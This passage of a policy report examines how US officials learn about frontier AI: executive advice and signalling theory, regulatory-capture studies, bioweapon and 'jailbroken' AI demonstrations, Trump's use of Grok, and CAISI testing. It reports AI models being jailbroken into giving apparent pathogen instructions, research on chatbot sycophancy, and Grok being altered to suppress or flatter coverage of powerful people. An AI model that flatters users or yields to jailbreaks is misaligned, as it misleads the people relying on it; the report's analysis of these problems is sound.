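Finally, the model covers a single conversation, but executives meet officials repeatedly and have reputations to protect. This should make them more careful about claims that officials can soon check against events. They have much less reason to be careful with a forecast about 2030, since many of the officials who hear it will have left office by then.

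### A second adviser with the opposite interest

Asking a second adviser may not get an official the whole truth if that adviser is also biased. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn, in front of each other, to a decision-maker who knows their biases. The model has no equilibrium in which the two advisers together reveal everything they know.

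If both advisers lean the same way, the official does no better with both than with the less biased one alone. If they lean in opposite directions, the second adviser helps, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggerations. In the 1999 version, the exception is a pair of "extremists", whose biases are so large that neither conveys anything. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that an extended debate that allows rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

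This helps explain why officials gained so little from hearing Altman and Nadella together in May 2023. It also applies to the open letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang published on July 24, 2026, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 100 companies signed it, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy. If all of them had the same information and leaned the same way, an official would have learned nothing new from the hundredth signature.

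In practice the signatories know different things and have different interests. Cisco, for example, may know how its customers use open models, which Nvidia doesn't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the signatories, and both sell access to closed models that compete with open ones. Their signatures are therefore better evidence than Nvidia's, but only slightly, because both companies also release open models.

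Officials have difficulty finding advisers who are both well informed about a company's AI and opposed to the company. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus disagreed with Altman in public and could rebut him, as the theory recommends, but he had never had access to GPT-4's internals. Critics usually lack this kind of information because most people who have it work for the companies. A rival developer is often the only adviser who is both informed and opposed, but it also has its own interests.

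### Claims that officials can check

Officials can learn much more when companies can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose ten developers each run the same test of how often their model helps a user plan a cyberattack, and an official can verify any result they show him. The developer with the best result will show it. The official will then assume that the other nine did worse, so the second-best developer has a reason to show its result too. This continues until only one developer is silent, and the official can infer that it had the worst result.

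Even a single company's silence is informative if the official knows that the result exists and what the company would like him to believe. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If he isn't, competition is not generally enough, though it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Under Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of the condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

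These conditions rarely hold in Washington. Staff who don't know which tests a company has run can't draw conclusions from a missing result. The danger may also be one that no company wants to reveal, such as a weakness that all frontier models share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could then compete fiercely for contracts without any of them telling officials about it.

Many claims fall between checkable evidence and cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines this middle ground, where people can lie but suffer some consequence for it. Sworn testimony to Congress is one example. The oath made it risky for Altman to lie outright in May 2023, but it did not make his forecasts about jobs any easier to check.

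### Costly signals

A company can also make its claim believable by doing something that would not be worthwhile if the claim were false. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 account of higher education. *Good News and Bad News* summarizes it as saying that education lets talented workers show employers their talent. A degree works as a signal if it is easier for talented people to get. Dean argues more generally that signals stay reliable when different types of sender face different costs.

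A developer might send such a signal by delaying a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains $50 million if officials believe its model is dangerous, perhaps because they then adopt rules it likes. Delaying a safe model costs it $80 million in lost sales. Delaying a dangerous one costs only $30 million, because the company avoids some of the harm and lawsuits from an early release. The company would therefore lose $30 million overall by delaying a safe model but gain $20 million by delaying a dangerous one, so an official who saw the delay could believe the warning.

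If the delay cost $40 million whether or not the company's claim was true, both companies would delay and the official would learn nothing. A sacrifice, however large, is informative only if a company with a false claim would refuse to make it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it would, because they don't know what the company would have earned otherwise. For example, a company that is short of computing power may lose little by restricting a new model to a few customers. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 may be a costly signal of danger, but the restriction may also have cost the company little.

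Refusing customers is another possible signal. In October 2025, according to a summary by the website AllMind AI, Amodei cited Anthropic's decision to restrict Chinese-controlled companies' access to its services despite the lost revenue. This is decent evidence that the company takes competition with China seriously, but not that its models are dangerous, since a company could refuse Chinese customers for patriotic or political reasons while thinking its products safe.

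Government action can also cost a company money. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company said it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the ban on June 30. Anthropic didn't choose this cost, so the episode isn't itself evidence that its warnings were sincere. But it showed that officials who believe a model is dangerous may take it off the market. Amodei kept warning about AI in his essay that September, after his company had learned how much such a belief could cost it. That makes his later warnings somewhat more credible than his earlier ones.

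### Whether warnings cost the companies that make them

Many people find developers' warnings convincing because companies usually praise their products. In June 2025, for example, Amodei described a troubling internal test of Anthropic's newest model in a New York Times essay that asked Congress for transparency rules, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. The case for believing him has five steps:

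1. Warning about its own product costs a company money, through lost customers or stricter rules.
2. A company would not pay that cost for a claim it thought was false.
3. A company that warns therefore probably believes its warning.
4. The company knows its own models better than any outsider does.
5. The warning is therefore probably true.

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Vice President JD Vance had made a milder version of the charge in Paris that February, when he suggested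 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The charge combines two claims. The first is that warnings advertise the product, since a model that could break into a bank must be very good at writing software. The second, which is older, is that strict rules protect large developers, which can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions of dollars in revenue. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks was still making the second claim in August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* also argues that regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

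Anthropic's growth gives the charge some support. Its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, according to AllMind AI's summary. By December it was the fourth most valuable private company in the world, according to its head of national security's Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). The warnings hadn't ruined the business, but they may have driven away some customers, since nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had warned less.

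The company's first replies mostly avoided the argument. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, agreed with Vance about maximizing helpful uses of AI. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Agreeing with Vance may have been good diplomacy, but it doesn't show that the company's warnings are sincere.

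The details of the rules are a better reply. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a California bill on transparency for frontier developers, and Amodei pointed out that it exempted startups. A law can't keep startups out of the market if it doesn't apply to them. Sacks could answer that legislators might lower the threshold later, or that the law still burdens the rivals just above it. Those worries are fair but much weaker than the original charge.

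There is also some tension in the critics' case. Another critic in the Fortune article blamed Amodei for the public's hostility to AI and thought this hostility was making business difficult for AI companies. If that critic is right, warnings do hurt the companies' business, as the first step of the argument requires. Both complaints could be true if one developer gets the publicity while the hostility hurts the whole industry, but it would then hurt Anthropic too.

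A company's warnings can also differ in how much they hurt its business. According to the Internet Governance Project, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately told officials in mid-2026 that Chinese firms were catching up by "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on the American models' answers. Action against distillation would protect both companies' sales. The claim may well be true, but it lacks the added credibility of a warning that would hurt their business, so officials should ask for evidence. Amodei says he has "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, Axios reported. A ban would have helped his company, so Sacks's account would have looked considerably stronger if Amodei had wanted one.

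The later steps of the argument have problems that don't depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they had any models of their own to study, so their fears don't come only from inside knowledge. A developer knows best what its current model did in a test, but it has no special insight into how many office workers will lose their jobs in 2030. A company's sincere belief is therefore fairly good evidence about test results but weak evidence for forecasts about society.

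A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. If Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, officials should stop treating its warnings as admissions against its own interest and treat them as claims from an interested party, to be checked where possible. They would still have no grounds to assume that the danger is small.

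The same reasoning applies to reassurance from other companies. Nvidia profits when more people run AI models, and restrictions on open models or chip exports would reduce its sales. When Huang tells officials that such restrictions are unnecessary, he has reason to say so whether or not it is true. In the cheap-talk model, his "low" could mean any of a wide range of risk levels. Investors who fund startups, including Sacks, a venture capitalist with AI investments, have a similar interest in light regulation.

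An official who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI models should also discount Huang's reassurances, since Huang sells chips. Huang could reasonably reply that he has a long-term reason to take danger seriously, because a catastrophe involving AI would be terrible for Nvidia, and that he deals with nearly every developer. Anthropic could likewise point to its own long-term interest in being accurate. In both cases, the useful evidence is what someone else can verify or what the speaker would have preferred not to say.

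### What studies of industry influence have found

*Regulatory capture* means shaping rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy has to harm the public interest and industry influence has to have caused it. By that definition, a company that lobbies for a good law isn't engaged in capture, nor is a bad law capture if officials wrote it without industry influence.

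Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British policy experts. No interviewee worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The lead author showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

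| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a threat to the race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding of and partnerships with academics | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding details of a model | 9 |
| Officials' deference to executives' status or technical reputation | 7 |
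| Influence through the media | 7 |

Company briefings can involve at least four of these channels. An executive at a dinner can choose the topic, argue for a policy, leave out an awkward test result and benefit from an official's wish to be close to what one interviewee called "the cool tech CEO". A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can produce new ones.

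The findings do not fit Sacks's charge well. Most of the interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that companies were currently seeking regulatory barriers or that such barriers would matter. One of these two said that the billions of dollars needed to train a model would do more than rules to keep rivals out. The former staffer did describe a version of Sacks's theory, in which large companies want the law to require what they already do so that competitors face the same expense. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, because companies that oppose regulation have made them when it suited their interests.

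Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study can't settle the matter, because its sample was small and not random, with only two people who had worked in Congress and none who spoke for the White House. The counts show which channels experts considered important, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also took place a year before Trump returned to office, when Congress and the Biden administration were still the main targets. The companies had hardly begun to make money from AI then, so one interviewee thought they weren't yet trying to keep out rivals, but that reason no longer applies.

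*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes central AI regulation, reaches a similar conclusion about what technology companies want. It warns that industry could capture a central regulator, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. The concession is credible because it weakens the paper's own case. The paper gives equal weight to the risk that lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose professions AI threatens could also press a regulator to protect them.

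Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of what they classify as capture mechanisms. They searched news articles about large international AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. This supports the view that companies mostly push for weaker rules. But news coverage of summits misses private meetings, and an article that describes a company's tactic doesn't show that the tactic changed a law.

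*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. It counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. This agrees with Wei's interviews. An expert mentioned information overload in only one of them.

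Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to comments, so the count leaves out some of the companies' evidence. It also covers only public comments, where businesses may cite less evidence because they have better ways to reach officials. A chief executive who can call the commerce secretary has little need to put his best evidence in a public comment. Public comments can't show how much officials learn from private conversations, or how often the companies mislead them.

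## Officials using chatbots and watching demonstrations

An official who doubts a company's claims about its model can try the model or watch someone else use it. Real output is harder to dismiss than an executive's statements, but it can still mislead, because someone chose the task and the official sees only a few of the answers the model might have given.

Officials who use a chatbot themselves choose the task, usually something familiar such as drafting a speech or asking about the news. They see every attempt, including the failures, but they make few attempts and rarely keep count. Few people put the same question to a second model or ask it again from the opposite point of view, so they usually have no other answer to compare.

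In a staged demonstration, the presenter picks the task and has often rehearsed it. At the House dinner in May 2023, Sam Altman had ChatGPT draft a bill to name a post office, a task it was almost certain to do well. The audience typically sees one or two attempts, but not the attempts that failed, the expertise behind the prompt, or how much of the same material a search engine would have found. A presenter with ten minutes of an official's time will show an example that works, even with no intent to mislead.

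### What Biden saw before his 2023 order

Joe Biden signed his AI order in October 2023 after months of meetings in which people showed him what AI could do. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, described the meetings to Boak and O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*. Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a fake conversation. Reed called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". At the signing, Biden said he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?", according to Kilander (2023), in *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission*.

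Biden was unusually well placed to judge this demonstration without an expert's help, because he knew his own voice and knew he had never said those words. One example was also enough, because the question was whether such fakes were possible.

Boak and O'Brien report that the prospect of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labeling and watermarking AI content, and the order told the Commerce Department to write guidance on both. Few cases show such a close match between what an official saw and what he then signed. But the account comes from Biden and a close aide, who both had reason to present the president as attentive. The companies' voluntary pledges of July 2023 had also included work on watermarking, so the demonstrations may better explain why Biden cared about the provision than how it got into the order.

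That summer or fall at Camp David, Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The film could have affected the president's mood as much as a careful briefing, even though it isn't evidence about real AI systems.

Legislators have also staged demonstrations. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing at which Altman testified by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Blumenthal already knew what the software could do, so the recording is evidence of how he wanted to persuade his colleagues and the public rather than how he formed his own view.

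### A box of test tubes at the White House

Officials are much less able to judge a demonstration about biology. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes containing ingredients for a recipe supplied by a chatbot. If assembled correctly, the ingredients could have started a pandemic.

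Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* almost certainly tells the other half of the story. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for help with a dangerous pathogen and got accurate instructions. He packed the unassembled pieces into a box, and a colleague, whom Dance doesn't name, took it to a White House meeting on biological risks.

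The box showed that a chatbot could give accurate help to someone like Esvelt, who had been warning about misuse of biology for years, knew what to ask and could recognize a correct answer. A beginner might have asked worse questions or missed wrong answers, and would still have had to do the laboratory work. The officials in the room couldn't tell from the test tubes how much of the result came from Esvelt.

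Casagrande gave a much fuller account that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), which he submitted to the Senate's eighth Insight Forum. Anthropic had first approached Gryphon, a biosecurity consultancy, to test its models. Casagrande explains that his team wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times, because a model gives different answers to the same question. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time, but they also made mistakes and invented things. He called it a major shortcoming that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to measure how much the models would help an attacker. The box reached the White House, but most senators skipped the session that received this statement.

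The demonstration may have affected policy. The October 2023 order directed the government to create guardrails against using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials, and two days later Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons", as Semafor reported. But officials were hearing the same warning elsewhere. Dario Amodei had given Congress a similar one in July, and Casagrande's firm had been working with developers since February. The box probably made an existing concern more vivid, but it is hard to say how much more it did.

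By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, and some of them could have questioned a presenter closely. According to several unnamed former officials in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. If they are right, White House staff shown a similar box now would be less able to judge whether an impressive demonstration was sound.

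### How much a few attempts can prove

A single success proves that a model can do something, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will do it, especially if the presenter chose which attempt to show. Suppose a model gives a correct and dangerous answer 5 percent of the time. A presenter who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one such answer. An audience that sees only that answer can't distinguish this model from one that is right every time.

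A low success rate might not reassure anyone, since an attacker can also ask 50 times, but he would then have to work out which two or three answers were right. Casagrande's staff had advanced degrees in microbiology or virology and could do that. Officials therefore need to know who can make use of the model's occasional successes, which a demonstration by an expert doesn't show.

It is just as easy to read too much into clean results. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for something harmful 20 times and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.14. So the official can be 95 percent confident only that the chatbot fails less than about one time in seven.

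| Attempts, all with a clean result | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger samples, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would try. Twenty versions of the same polite request are much weaker evidence than 20 attempts by people trying hard to get around the safeguards.

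A model may fail at a useful task because the prompt is poor or the model is old. Casagrande and the developers also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. He thought his team would probably have concluded that the risk was low if it had done the study a year earlier. An official who tried a free chatbot once in 2023 and gave up when it invented a court case saw a real failure, but that product no longer exists.

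The larger experiment that Casagrande wanted came more than two years later. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to the concerns that the test tubes had illustrated. The core task was completed by 5.2 percent of those who could use AI (about four people) and 6.6 percent of those who worked without it (about five).

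The trial and the demonstration don't contradict each other. Esvelt showed that a chatbot could supply good instructions, while the trial measured whether beginners with a chatbot could do the work. Instructions may be of little use to people who have never worked in a laboratory. An official who wants to know how much AI helps beginners should give the trial much more weight than the demonstration, because the trial had a comparison group and reported its failures.

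The trial was still small for such a rare outcome. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about nine percentage points lower with AI to about six points higher. A six-point increase would nearly double the success rate of the group without AI, so the result rules out a very large benefit to beginners, but not one that would worry a biosecurity official.

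The models in the trial also dated from mid-2025. Recruiting novices and watching them work takes months, so the results of any such trial will be about models that developers have already replaced. Newer models may explain a failed step better, and people may have become more skilled at asking for help. But an official can't assume that the beginners would have succeeded with newer models. If they failed because they lacked hands-on practice, a model with more knowledge of biology might not change much. Finding out requires repeating the trial with newer models, and a 2026 demonstration, however alarming, can't substitute for that.

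### Demonstrations on Capitol Hill

Members of Congress and their staff have seen many more demonstrations since 2023, mostly from groups that worry about AI. On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought research teams to a House office building to show live AI systems. The group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* advertised direct access to the researchers. With that access, a staffer could ask how many attempts an exhibit had taken, which a polished video doesn't allow.

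CivAI, a nonprofit that Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded in 2023, may be the most frequent presenter. By its own count, it has given more than 100 briefings to government and civil society groups. In Sacramento, it used personalized simulations to show state legislative staff how people could use AI for fraud and disinformation, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Personalized examples are more memorable, and a staffer can judge a fake message from a colleague almost as well as Biden could judge an imitation of his own voice.

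Hansen later built an app that got popular AI models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Users could click on any step for clarification. He gave about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington, as TIME reported in *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. TIME wrote only that the models gave what "appeared to be" instructions, and few congressional staffers could tell whether those instructions would work.

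CivAI calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Interaction helps because a skeptical user can ask a follow-up question that the presenter didn't plan for. But the designers have already chosen the subject and written the prompts that get past the safeguards, and a user who clicks through the app doesn't see that work. The user could correctly conclude that the safeguards can fail but also wrongly believe that the AI's instructions are correct.

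In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed-door demonstration in which researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism center showed members and staff "jailbroken" AI. House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) explains that extremists are increasingly turning to models without the usual safeguards. The same center took part in a public exhibition on September 1. The University of Nebraska at Omaha (2026) reports that three staffers there watched a chatbot encourage a user to go ahead with a plan, and that one, who worked for a member from Louisiana, called it "a real wake-up call".

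These sessions accurately show what someone can do with an unrestricted model, but not how the ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude respond. Officials who confuse the two could adopt the wrong rule. Stricter safeguards on a company's own website could help a great deal if the danger comes from weak safeguards on popular products, but they will do little if it comes from models that anyone can download and modify.

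The staffers' reactions are weak evidence of influence. The presenter's university published the Louisiana staffer's remark, and a university has little reason to publicize reactions from people who were unimpressed. Staffers can also be shocked by a demonstration without changing their position. Better evidence would be a member who opposed a bill, attended a demonstration and then supported the bill, citing what the presenters had shown as a reason.

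### Trump's hours with Grok

The most consequential reported case of personal use is Donald Trump's. At a private Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy, according to *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), an interview and profile TIME published on October 1, 2026. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes this account.

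While Trump was ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok described Maduro as a repressive ruler whom most of the country disliked, and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate if he fell. The following month Trump ordered the mission that seized Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious", though that word is from TIME's summary of their accounts and isn't a quotation from Trump.

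TIME based its account of Grok's answer on one unnamed official, and the many other outlets that ran the story were repeating TIME. Because TIME is a respected publication, the meeting is fairly likely to have happened, but the wording of the answer is less certain.

The session combined personal use with a staged demonstration. Trump apparently asked whatever he liked for hours, so he was not limited to one flattering example chosen for him. But the product's owner was in the room, had spent heavily on Republican campaigns and wanted the government as a customer. Trump also could not know what instructions xAI had given the model.

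Those instructions can change what users read. In February 2025, Grok temporarily ignored sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking for approval. In November, a few weeks before the Oval Office meeting, Salon (2025) reported that Grok had ranked Musk among the top ten minds in history and rated him fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. No evidence has emerged that anyone adjusted Grok for Trump. The episodes show only that its answers about powerful people could be unreliable, and that xAI could alter them without users noticing.

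### What an agreeable chatbot can tell a president

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right. Participants also rated those answers higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them.

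This last result bears on Trump's reported opinion of Grok. A user who thinks a chatbot is brilliant may be reacting to its accuracy or to its agreement with them, and can't easily tell which. But the experiments concerned personal conflicts, so they can't establish what happened when Trump asked about Venezuela.

Grok's forecast came true, but this is weaker evidence of its judgment than it seems. Maduro was widely disliked, so a careful analyst would very likely have predicted celebrations, and so would a chatbot that always told users what they hoped to hear. The correct forecast therefore gave Trump little help in telling whether Grok's answers were sound or merely agreeable.

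A more useful question would have been what might go wrong in the year after Maduro's capture, because a careful adviser and a flatterer would answer it differently. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* points out that Venezuelans had still not had free and fair elections by October 2026. Trump could also have had an aide ask the same question from a neutral account, or ask for the best case against the operation. If the answers had changed with the user's identity or apparent wishes, he would have had reason to discount them.

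Chatbots don't always give powerful people the answers they want. In late September 2026, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered government portal. When The Daily Beast asked it whether he had won the 2020 election, its answer was that Joe Biden had won. This was only one question from a news outlet, but it weakens the claim that every system close to the president will give him flattering answers.

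The Daily Beast's headline suggests that Grok talked Trump into a war, which goes well beyond TIME's account. Trump's question implies that he was already considering Maduro's capture. His government was also already applying pressure through a maritime blockade, a campaign against drug cartels and the designation of Maduro's government as a terrorist organization, according to a Euronews report cited by International Business Times UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans* (2026). Grok may have made Trump more confident about a decision he was inclined to take anyway. The meeting may have had more effect on his opinion of AI, since officials said he was impressed with the product, but he already viewed the industry favorably for other reasons.

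Trump's chatbot prompts could settle some of this. On October 28, 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump demanding that he preserve them. They argued that chatbot questions and answers are presidential records, which belong to the public under a 1978 law. They also asked for a briefing by November 11 on the president's chatbot use, including any in the presence of outsiders such as Musk. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). Democrats will control both committees from January 2027 and could then issue subpoenas.

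A complete log would be much better evidence than a participant's memory. It would show how Trump worded the question about Maduro, whether he asked it more than once and whether Musk suggested any of the prompts. Outsiders could also ask Grok the same questions, though they would need the December 2025 version for a fair comparison.

### Chatbots in everyday government work

Ordinary staff now have access to chatbots as well. The House allowed its staff limited use of a paid version of ChatGPT in 2023. It barred Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 but began rolling it out in September 2025. Also in 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged introductory prices of $1 per agency for ChatGPT or Claude, 47 cents for Google's Gemini and 42 cents for Grok. The companies presumably expect to earn more from these customers later. Using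 the chatbots may also give officials a better opinion of the companies.

Grok's mixed reception suggests that officials can have access to a chatbot without approving of it. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring Grok's application for a high-level security authorization, and that the Treasury and the health department use it to varying degrees, but that it has had trouble gaining acceptance among workers elsewhere in government. The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, a hostile account that relies on the Wall Street Journal, describes a GSA report that found Grok too easily influenced by biased data or outside meddling. Ed Forst, a top GSA official, issued a warning that reached the White House, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, called a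 senior xAI executive.

Trump and Wiles had therefore formed opposite impressions of the same product within a few months. Trump had spent hours talking to the chatbot, while Wiles had been warned about it by an official whose agency had examined it. Both impressions could be accurate, because a chatbot may answer questions about politics well and still be a security risk. Trump would have learned almost nothing about that risk by using the chatbot, even for hours.

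Whether daily chatbot use changes officials' views on AI policy is still mostly guesswork. Comparing staff who use chatbots with those who don't would be misleading, because enthusiasts usually sign up first. An agency could learn more by giving randomly chosen offices access a few months before the rest and surveying everyone before and after. It could ask how much they trust AI companies, what they expect AI to do within five years and which rules they support. The agency would also have some of the necessary records because, according to FedScoop, the National Archives tells agencies to keep the AI questions and results they rely on to make decisions.

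## Government testing of frontier models

Government testers run each task several times and record the failures, so their evaluations can show how often a model succeeds, unlike a staged demonstration or a few hours of using a chatbot. CAISI is the main civilian testing body in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same American models, and its public reports are a good guide to how these tests work.

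### CAISI's agreements and budget

NIST founded CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It acted on instructions from President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the institute's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

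Biden's order separately required companies to share the results of their own safety tests. Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025, but the voluntary agreements remained in place.

In November 2024 the institute formed a task force called TRAINS to bring in specialists from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, who came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The task force lets civilian testers consult nuclear weapons experts, and lets other agencies hear about results without waiting for a published report.

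In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for malign influence in foreign AI systems, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The last task can conflict with testing, because finding a serious flaw in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to act. CAISI continued testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

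On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements support testing in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities.

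CAISI now had access to five developers' models, but it was losing support in the White House. White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they finished the June executive order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

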